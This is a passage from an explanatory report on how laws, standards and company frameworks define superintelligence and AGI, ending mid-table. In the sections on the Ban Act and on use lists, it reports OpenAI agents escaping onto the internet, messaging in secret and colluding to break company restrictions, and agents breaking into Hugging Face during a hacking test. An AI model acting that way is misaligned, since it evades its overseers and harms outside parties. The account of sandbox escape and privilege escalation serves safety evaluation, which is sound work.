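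## Defining superintelligence

Researchers usually define superintelligence, like AGI, by comparing a system with people, but they set a higher threshold. For decades the exact threshold hardly mattered, because nobody had to decide whether a particular product had reached it. That changed in September 2026. On 23 September, two American lawmakers introduced a bill that would make building superintelligence a crime, and on 29 September the president told federal agencies to call AI in general "super intelligence".

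### From Good's machine to the 2025 statement

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

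The argument assumes that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. It does not require a machine that meets the full definition of ultraintelligence. A machine that was better than everyone at designing AI but useless at law and poetry would not meet it, yet could still start an intelligence explosion. Lawmakers who fear one therefore have a reason to regulate the ability to do AI research separately, as the 2026 bill does.

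The philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and that they do some things worse than a single brain, such as holding a conversation. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it more briefly as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

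The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Anyone drafting a definition has to decide which of these forms to count. For example, an AI that wrote contracts as well as an average lawyer, but a thousand times faster, would be superhuman if measured by contracts per hour but only average if measured by the quality of each contract.

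On the DeepMind grid, artificial superintelligence is the top level for general systems. Systems at this level outperform every human. The paper adds that they might also do things people cannot do at all, such as communicating with animals.

The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

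| Definition | Compared with | Required lead | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person, however clever | "Far" | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | "Much" | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains of interest |
| DeepMind grid, top level | Every person | Any | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
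| Statement, 2025 | "All humans" | "Significantly" | Essentially all cognitive tasks |

### One person, the best experts or everyone together

Good's comparison with a single person is stricter than it looks. Let s(t) be the system's performance on task t, and hᵢ(t) the performance of person i. Good requires

s(t) ≫ hᵢ(t) for every person i and every task t

where ≫ means "is far greater than". This is the same as requiring s(t) ≫ maxᵢ hᵢ(t), so the machine has to beat the best chess player at chess and the best chemist at chemistry, although no human being is both. Good's test and Bostrom's comparison with "the best human brains" therefore come to nearly the same thing.

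Surpassing the combined ability of humanity is much harder than surpassing any one person. If designing an airliner takes 10,000 engineers five years, or 50,000 engineer-years, an AI that could do the work of the 100 best engineers would need 500 years to design it alone. That AI would be superintelligent by Good's test, because it surpasses each engineer, but it would be far slower than one aircraft manufacturer. If its developer ran 1,000 copies, they would have the capacity of 100,000 engineers and, with perfect coordination, would finish in six months. A definition based on people's combined ability therefore has to specify whether it counts one copy of the AI or all the copies its developer can run.

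"All humans" in the 2025 statement could mean each person individually or everyone together. The statement does not specify which, but the first reading is more natural because people mostly perform cognitive tasks alone or in small groups. In its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI compared AI with both individuals and groups, saying it was conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

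The required lead is just as loose. Chess is one of the few fields that could put a number on it. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is d points higher than an opponent's can expect a score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 10 points gives an expected score of 51%, and a lead of 700 points gives 98%. Either lead over the world's best player would be enough on the DeepMind grid, but only the larger one plausibly counts as "far" or "greatly". Few other intellectual activities have a scale like this, so in most fields an auditor could not measure whether a system's lead was significant.

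### The gap in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989 has no entry for superintelligence, and draft Amendment 1 does not add one.

A committee that uses the word "superintelligence" in a standard has to define it or leave readers to rely on its ordinary meaning, which varies. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* describes it as AI that would surpass human abilities "in nearly all domains". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a news report from Congress, describes it as AI that surpasses AGI, which could equal human reasoning. Both put superintelligence above human level, but neither specifies which humans are the benchmark or how far AI must exceed them.

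Basing the definition of superintelligence on the official AGI entry would make the problem worse, because that entry defines AGI only in the weak sense. If a committee defined superintelligence as "an AI system that exceeds the performance of AGI", a slightly better AI office assistant could qualify.

The committee could write its own entry, such as "AI system that performs better than the best human specialist at every task listed in Annex A". That would fit the ISO and IEC drafting rules, but the committee would still need to agree on the list and on the time and tools allowed to the specialist and the system. It should not add "and that people cannot control", because a developer that believed its safeguards worked could then argue that its system was not a superintelligence and so was exempt from the standard's safeguard requirements.

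The lack of a definition has one advantage. Other standards copy the vocabulary's definitions word for word, so if it had defined superintelligence in 2022, many of them would now contain a guess about future technology.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal faced the same drafting problem when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. According to the text on congress.wiki, a site that reproduces bills, the programme is meant to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to oversee the technology.

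AI is "artificial superintelligence" under the bill if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

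Requiring all three narrows the definition considerably. A system that answered every question better than any expert, but did nothing until asked, would fall outside it unless a developer could easily turn it into an autonomous agent. The condition about human control creates the loophole just described, although the words "may" and "plausibly" make it harder to use. A developer would have to show that its system could not plausibly escape control, which is much more than showing that it never had.

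Fairly little depends on the definition, because a training compute threshold determines developers' duties under the bill. The definition mainly guides what the testers look for. If it were badly drafted, Congress would receive a misleading report.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have far greater consequences, because the bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has not become law.

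A system can qualify as a superintelligence by either its performance or how dangerous it is. On the day of the announcement, the sponsors described these tests one way in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), and another way in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives an account of the introduced bill that differs from both.

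| Document | Performance test | Danger test |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Has the capacity to overthrow human governments |
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or is easy to modify so that it does | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
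| Introduced bill, as reported by Stan | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The Associated Press had the bill before its release, and its report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. If the two reporters followed the text closely, the sponsors set a higher threshold in the bill than in the summary.

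A ban on systems that "match" human performance would ban AGI in the strong sense, which matches human performance by definition.

There is a case for setting the threshold for superintelligence at human level. Software that works as well as a person can usually work faster, and its owner can copy it thousands of times, so it may outperform people collectively almost at once. Also, a ban that covered only systems that significantly outperform all humans would not take effect until somebody had built one. The drawback of the lower threshold is that the law would apply the word to systems most people would not call superintelligent.

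None of the three versions specifies which humans the system is compared with. The hypothetical system from the discussion of AGI, excellent at written work but barely able to process audio, scored above the median skilled adult in eight of ten abilities. If "human performance" in the bill means that of the median skilled adult, the system beats it in most domains and is a banned superintelligence, although its AGI Score of 80% is too low for it to count as an AGI. If the bill means the performance of the best specialist in each field, the system does not beat it in any field. A developer could face 20 years in prison depending on which comparison a court uses.

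The summary and the 2025 bill both use the phrase "easily be modified", but it is unclear how much work counts as easy. Adding tools to a model in an afternoon is surely easy. Spending a month and a few million dollars on further training may also be easy for a large laboratory, but a university with the same model could not afford it. If "easily" depends on the developer's resources, the same model could be legal on a university's computers and illegal on a company's.

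The danger test does not require general intelligence. An AI that could only plan and carry out the release of an engineered virus might meet it. The sponsors may well want to ban such a system, but the legal term "superintelligence" would then cover two different things. The summary's phrase "undermining the U.S. government" is also much weaker than disempowering humanity, and critics of a government are often accused of undermining it.

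A bill in the United Kingdom also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). A developer that works in both countries would need to check the two definitions separately.

### Whether the ban would reach existing AI

The Act also forbids systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. According to Del Schlangen's article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these characteristics, and the ban includes deployment inside the developer's own company.

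The first trait on the list is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The list also includes bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories already develop, citing a September press release in which the bill's sponsors described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. If that description is accurate, those models display two of the six traits.

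He also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If AI contributed more than half of the added speed, progress without it would have been less than 1.5 times the earlier rate, so AI made progress more than a third faster (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). The bill does not define "greatly" with a figure, so a prosecutor and a developer could both use this estimate. Schlangen points out, however, that the bill does not qualify the word "automate" in this way.

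Automating "the process" of research can fairly be read to mean automating all of it, from choosing a question to interpreting the result. Under that reading, a coding assistant that automates only some steps would not have this trait. But many ordinary products could still have one of the other traits in the bill. Any chatbot that can convincingly play the murderer in a detective game has some capacity to deceive humans, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions to avoid repeating a mistake is arguably modifying its functions.

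The vagueness is more serious because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a risk. A developer that had read METR's estimate and carried on would struggle to say it had not known of the risk.

When Casar introduced the bill, two months before Schlangen's article, he said that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. The bill's temporary pause on development applies only to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. But the ban on precursor traits is a separate provision, and Schlangen mentions no such limit when describing it, so Casar's assurance is a weaker answer to Schlangen's complaint than to one about the pause.

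The sponsors could more strongly reply that they want to cover some existing models. Their announcement describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar wanted Congress to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control", and anyone who shares that view would consider a definition that missed such systems too narrow. The sponsors also argue that the bill only makes companies keep their promises, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards prove inadequate.

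Some people in the industry agree. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who called a ban on developing superintelligence "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, also supported the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' fears, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

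Schlangen is right about the wording of the precursor ban. One could coherently reply that the sponsors meant to include current models, but that would concede his main point, and it is hard to reconcile with the bill's title, which describes a ban on superintelligence. A clearer bill would name the existing systems it was meant to stop, or at least specify how much faster research has to become for the ban to apply.

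In November, Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The bill would focus on the step on which Good's argument depends. It would also need a new definition, because the Ban Act uses the phrase only once and does not define it.

### The executive order on "super intelligence"

President Trump ordered US agencies to call all AI "super intelligence" while Congress was considering a ban on superintelligence. He had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between two alternatives. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

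The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, directs federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Croxton (2026), *'Super Intelligence'*, a Defense One article on the president's new term, describes it as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

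The order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. This covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. In official American usage, "super intelligence" therefore includes systems such as spam filters. Unlike the definitions by Good, Bostrom and the 2025 statement, the order's definition does not compare a system's abilities with those of humans.

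The executive order leaves the wording of existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that only Congress can change the scope of the statutes. As a first step, the order directs the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence, including possible changes to the definition of AI. Wiley says a new definition could affect provisions including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the legal basis for NIST's work on AI standards.

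Kratsios's 60-day deadline was 28 November 2026. It is not clear whether he met it, and a submission to the president does not have to be public.

NIST modified its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), within a day, on 30 September 2026. The page now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts", including its work on testing, guidelines and standards. It still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, so guidance for ordinary AI appears under a heading that a week earlier would have suggested machines more intelligent than any human.

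*AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for privacy professionals, describes the practical difficulty as managing two vocabularies. Federal documents may refer to SI while state laws, contracts, company policies and suppliers' questionnaires still refer to AI. For most purposes, a reader can treat the two terms as equivalent. Documents that already used "superintelligence" in the older sense are harder to interpret. For example, a company might promise its investors that it will "never develop superintelligence" and then bid for a federal contract to supply "SI tools" for sorting mail. The bid would not break the promise as the company meant it, but someone applying the federal definition would conclude that it did.

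Spelling does not reliably show which sense a writer means. The order writes the term as two words and Bostrom writes it as one, but Dickey's article spells the federal term both ways, as "superintelligence" in the summary and "super intelligence" in the text. Adding "artificial" won't always help either, because Sanders and Casar use "artificial superintelligence" for what they want to ban. If Congress passed their bill and also adopted the order's definition, a developer could legally build "super intelligence" but could go to prison for building "artificial superintelligence".

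The order does not bind ISO, IEC or the European committees, and their standards continue to use "artificial intelligence". Wiley warns that federal terms may come to differ from those in international standards, state laws and company compliance programmes. An American expert who brings a NIST document to an SC 42 meeting may therefore have to convert its terms to the ones SC 42 uses. Any standard that needs the older sense of superintelligence will have to include its own definition, and committees would be wise not to cite American federal usage for it.

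## Setting scope by use or dangerous capability instead

Some researchers think safety rules should avoid terms such as LLM, AGI and superintelligence. A rule against unfair hiring software could apply to any software that ranks job applicants, and a rule on cyberattacks could apply to any model that can carry one out. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) made this argument about the term "artificial intelligence" and also applied it to AGI.

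### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett starts from what courts and legislators already expect of a legal definition. Such a definition should not cover cases that need no regulation or miss cases that do. People should be able to tell clearly whether it applies, preferably without expert knowledge and from information they normally have. It should also remain usable as technology advances.

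Several of these requirements come from higher law. EU legislation may not go further than its aims require, and it must let people know their exact obligations. In the United States, a court can strike down a statute so vague that people have to guess its meaning. These principles do not bind a committee writing a voluntary standard, but a company that wants to follow the standard needs the same clarity.

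Schuett graded existing definitions of AI against the six requirements, then did the same for definitions based on a technical approach (such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards), a use or a capability. "Yes" means definitions of that kind meet the requirement.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
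| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Definitions of AI are the worst way to set scope. A definition based on achieving goals covers a harmless game-playing program but misses a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goal.

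Schuett recommends combining techniques, uses and capabilities in one definition to make it more precise and less over-inclusive. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition systems that police use and that learned from labelled examples. But the definition can still be under-inclusive, because each added condition can exclude systems that should be covered. This rule would not cover a police system that learned to recognise faces without labels, even though that system could misidentify people just as badly.

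Schuett accepts that the grades are subjective, and those in the capability column now look generous. The "yes" for precision relies on examples such as the ability to move physical objects, which a system either has or lacks, but the capabilities that most worry AI developers today, such as helping a novice make a weapon, come in degrees.

One objection is that courts deal with imprecise words all the time. Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is close to the extreme. If the term were left to the courts, they would have to draw the line instead.

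Schuett also called the definition of AI in the European Commission's 2021 proposal an "empty shell", because the proposal's scope was really determined by a list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, so its definition of an AI system now matters more. The hypothetical program that sorts job applications with a points table probably falls outside that definition, and therefore outside the Act, even though hiring is on the list of high-risk uses.

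### The case against AGI as a legal term

Schuett doubts that any definition of AGI could be precise enough for a law, and suggests instead regulating abilities that could lead to AGI. One is recursive self-improvement, which Schuett defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". A spam filter that retrains every night on its users' corrections also meets this definition. A rule therefore has to name the capability and specify how much of it a system must have to be covered.

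In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI worsens six problems, which they call the illusion of consensus, supercharging bad science, presuming value-neutrality, the goal lottery, generality debt and normalized exclusion. They want researchers to set more specific goals, accept that several goals and approaches can be worthwhile, and include more disciplines and communities.

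The paper is about research, but the illusion of consensus is a problem for legislators too. Two legislators could vote for the same bill on AGI, one thinking of a system that performs many tasks satisfactorily and the other of a system that outperforms top experts. They might discover the disagreement only when a court had to apply the law.

One reason to keep the term AGI is that generality is itself part of the worry. A list of specific capabilities is easier to apply, but it covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw, and a system that is good at nearly everything could cause others. Schuett agrees that generality is the decisive capability of AGI, and rejects it as a legal criterion only because it is so hard to define.

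*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It sorts them by whether they describe a system's form, the route to building it, its effects on society or its critical capabilities. The review does not endorse a single definition, because people who build, study and regulate AI need different ones. It describes definitions based on effects or capabilities as usually more suitable for regulation.

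The review also warns of "governance misspecification". A law often regulates a technology as a stand-in for the problem it is meant to solve, but the technology it covers can stop matching that problem over time. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips became faster, officials had to change the figure six times within a decade, and the controls increasingly failed to keep computing power from American adversaries.

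### Rules for any AI system and rules for listed uses

Any organisation that provides or uses AI systems can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, whatever its size or the kind of model it uses. The standard therefore doesn't have to choose which technologies to cover. An organisation that adopts it has to assess the risks of its AI systems, consider their effects on people and society, and choose suitable controls. A bank with a chatbot and a farm with a fruit-sorting camera follow the same text but should end up with very different controls.

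This works because the standard regulates how an organisation manages AI and sets no fixed limits for particular products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks under Californian law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act, lists ISO 42001 among its influences. A drawback of the standard's breadth is that each organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system, so a company could obtain a certificate for one harmless product and leave out its most dangerous model.

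The EU's high-risk list is narrower. As adopted in 2024, Annex III of the AI Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as some medical devices, can also be high-risk. The same criteria apply to any system that meets the Act's definition of an AI system, whether it runs on an LLM, an image model or a small statistical model.

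The list has exceptions for systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a uniform layout probably qualifies, but one that ranks the candidates does not. The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people.

Defining scope by use is probably best for a harm such as unfair hiring, because the harm depends on what an employer does with the model's output. A general test of the model could not reveal whether a particular rejection was unfair. An employer also knows that it is hiring people, but may not know how much compute went into the model.

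### Capability thresholds at three AI companies

Several AI companies have adopted voluntary rules that apply once a model can do something dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes capability thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections. METR found that eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

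Three of the most detailed are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Dangers with thresholds | Main consequence of reaching one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at the "Critical" level |
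| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Planned protections and a published analysis of the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Security measures, and a safety case for the most serious levels |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Anthropic also recommends stronger protections for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to them on its own because competitors with weaker protections might then set the pace of AI development.

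The lists differ, so a model could cross a threshold at one company but none at another. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

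Anthropic's threshold for sabotage combines capability with use, much as Schuett recommended. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. A model with these abilities would not cross the threshold if its developer kept it isolated and gave it nothing important to do.

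The thresholds for automated research define recursive self-improvement in more measurable terms. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or AI that produces a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

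In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April after readers pointed out that the original could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. If AI tripled the rate of progress and both companies used the same baseline, this would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is a fivefold acceleration.

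### How a test result triggered duties at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

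On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. This uncertainty was enough to trigger stricter rules. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its parameters, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

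OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the training data contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs the code in web pages. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then gave it a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's rights and gained full control.

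On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The perfect ExploitBench score could not have established this alone, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws. The browser and operating system results are much closer to the threshold. However, the published account covers only one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise. Its framework allows this because it treats test results as one part of a wider judgement.

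In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections. The test results had clearly changed what the company did, but there was never a time when the instruction to halt development plainly applied. Before 1 September, OpenAI only suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed this, it already considered its safeguards adequate. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether its safeguards were adequate.

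### What use lists and capability thresholds miss

A list of uses does not cover a general model until somebody has chosen a use for it. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. No customer was involved, and OpenAI was only trying to measure what the agents could do. None of the eight areas in the EU's list of uses covers this situation. The EU covers such models in its separate rules on general-purpose AI, which again define them by generality and training compute.

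A use-based rule must also specify whose description of the use counts. The AI Act starts from the purpose that the provider states. If the maker of an office assistant leaves hiring out of its instructions, a recruitment agency may still use the assistant to rank applicants. Under Article 25, the agency can then become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to document and test the system, but it cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain the model.

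Capability thresholds can cover a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, but a developer learns whether its model has crossed one only by testing. If a scope clause covered "models that testing has shown to be capable of cyberattacks", a developer could avoid the rule by not testing. Removing the words about testing would close that loophole, but a developer could then break the rule without knowing that it applied. In either case, the rule needs another criterion for which models to test.

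The wording of the thresholds also makes them hard to audit. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons refers to "meaningful" help for novices, and its Critical level for cyberattacks refers to "hardened" targets. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A company can use such wording to guide its own decisions, but an outside auditor would need a list of tests with a cutoff score for each. Developers might then train their models to score just below the cutoffs.

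### A two-stage scope

A standard can impose duties in two stages, as Heim and Koessler propose for training compute. An easily established fact about a model triggers only a duty to test it, and heavier duties depend on the test results.

Google DeepMind similarly screens updated models. It first looks at the new version's origin, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks, and may run light versions of its danger tests. If the version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for its safety, the company carries out a full assessment, which includes "early warning" tests with alert levels designed to be reached before the model becomes dangerous. A new frontier model gets the full assessment before its first release outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

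OpenAI's framework requires automated tests for any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, including every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. If the results leave doubt, an internal advisory group can request a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. The framework still uses the vague word "frontier", but misclassifying a model does less damage than it would under a criminal law, because the word only helps to decide which models OpenAI tests.

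A hypothetical standard on cyberattacks shows how the two stages could work:

- **Filter:** The developer shall test any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or that scores within 10 points of the best published result on a named coding benchmark.
- **Threshold:** If the tests show that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help, the developer shall protect it against theft, restrict access to these abilities and monitor its use.

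| Model | Filter | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, weak at coding | Not met | None | No duties |
| Weather model, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Met through compute | Quick check finds that it cannot write code | No further duties |
| Small coding model trained on a larger model's outputs, 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | Met through the benchmark | Automated tests find attacks on known flaws only | No further duties until the next version |
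| General model, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Met through compute | Automated tests raise concern; experts confirm attacks using unknown flaws | Protection, restricted access and monitoring |

Flagging the weather model would be a bad mistake if the filter alone imposed the heavy duties, but here it takes perhaps an afternoon of the developer's time. The filter needs a second route to catch models like the small coding model, which is far below the compute threshold but may have gained some of the larger model's ability, judging by its benchmark score. Most developers run coding benchmarks anyway, so this route adds little work.

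Filtering models first can save a lot of money. Suppose developers release 200 models a year and an expert assessment costs $1 million. Assessing them all would cost $200 million. If the filter selects 20 models for automated tests at $20,000 each, and four of those go on to the experts, the tests cost $400,000 and the assessments $4 million. The total is $4.4 million, about 2% as much. These figures are invented, but a cheap filter comes first because of proportions like these. The savings can also pay for a lower filter threshold, which misses fewer dangerous models.

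Even with two stages, a model can be dangerous before its test results are in. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a duty to test should come with a duty to isolate the model during testing. Training can also be risky, since a model may acquire a dangerous ability weeks before anyone measures it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This duty would apply before the test results are in, so a standard that adopted it would have to define "frontier" using facts available at that point, such as the planned training compute or the abilities of the developer's previous model.

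## Which of today's systems each definition covers

The definitions often disagree about the same system. Six examples from current use illustrate this:

- the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which reads and writes text
- Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription model
- the image generator from the European Commission's worked example of training compute
- ESM3, a model that the American company EvolutionaryScale trained on proteins
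- Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 and which handles both text and images
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Fable 5.2 with permission to operate a computer

In the table, a question mark means the verdict depends on facts that are not public. "Arguably" and "doubtful" mean the definition's wording is unclear, so more facts might not help. The last column uses the summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by Sanders and Casar.

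| System | ISO/IEC draft: LLM | ISO/IEC draft: foundation model | EU: general-purpose AI model | SB 53: frontier model | ISO/IEC: AGI, weak sense | ISO/IEC: AGI, strong sense | Ban Act: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Yes: many language tasks | Yes: easy to adapt | Yes: 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, writes text | No: under 10²⁶ FLOP | Doubtful: many tasks, uneven results | No: text only | Probably not: weaker than people at much of its range |
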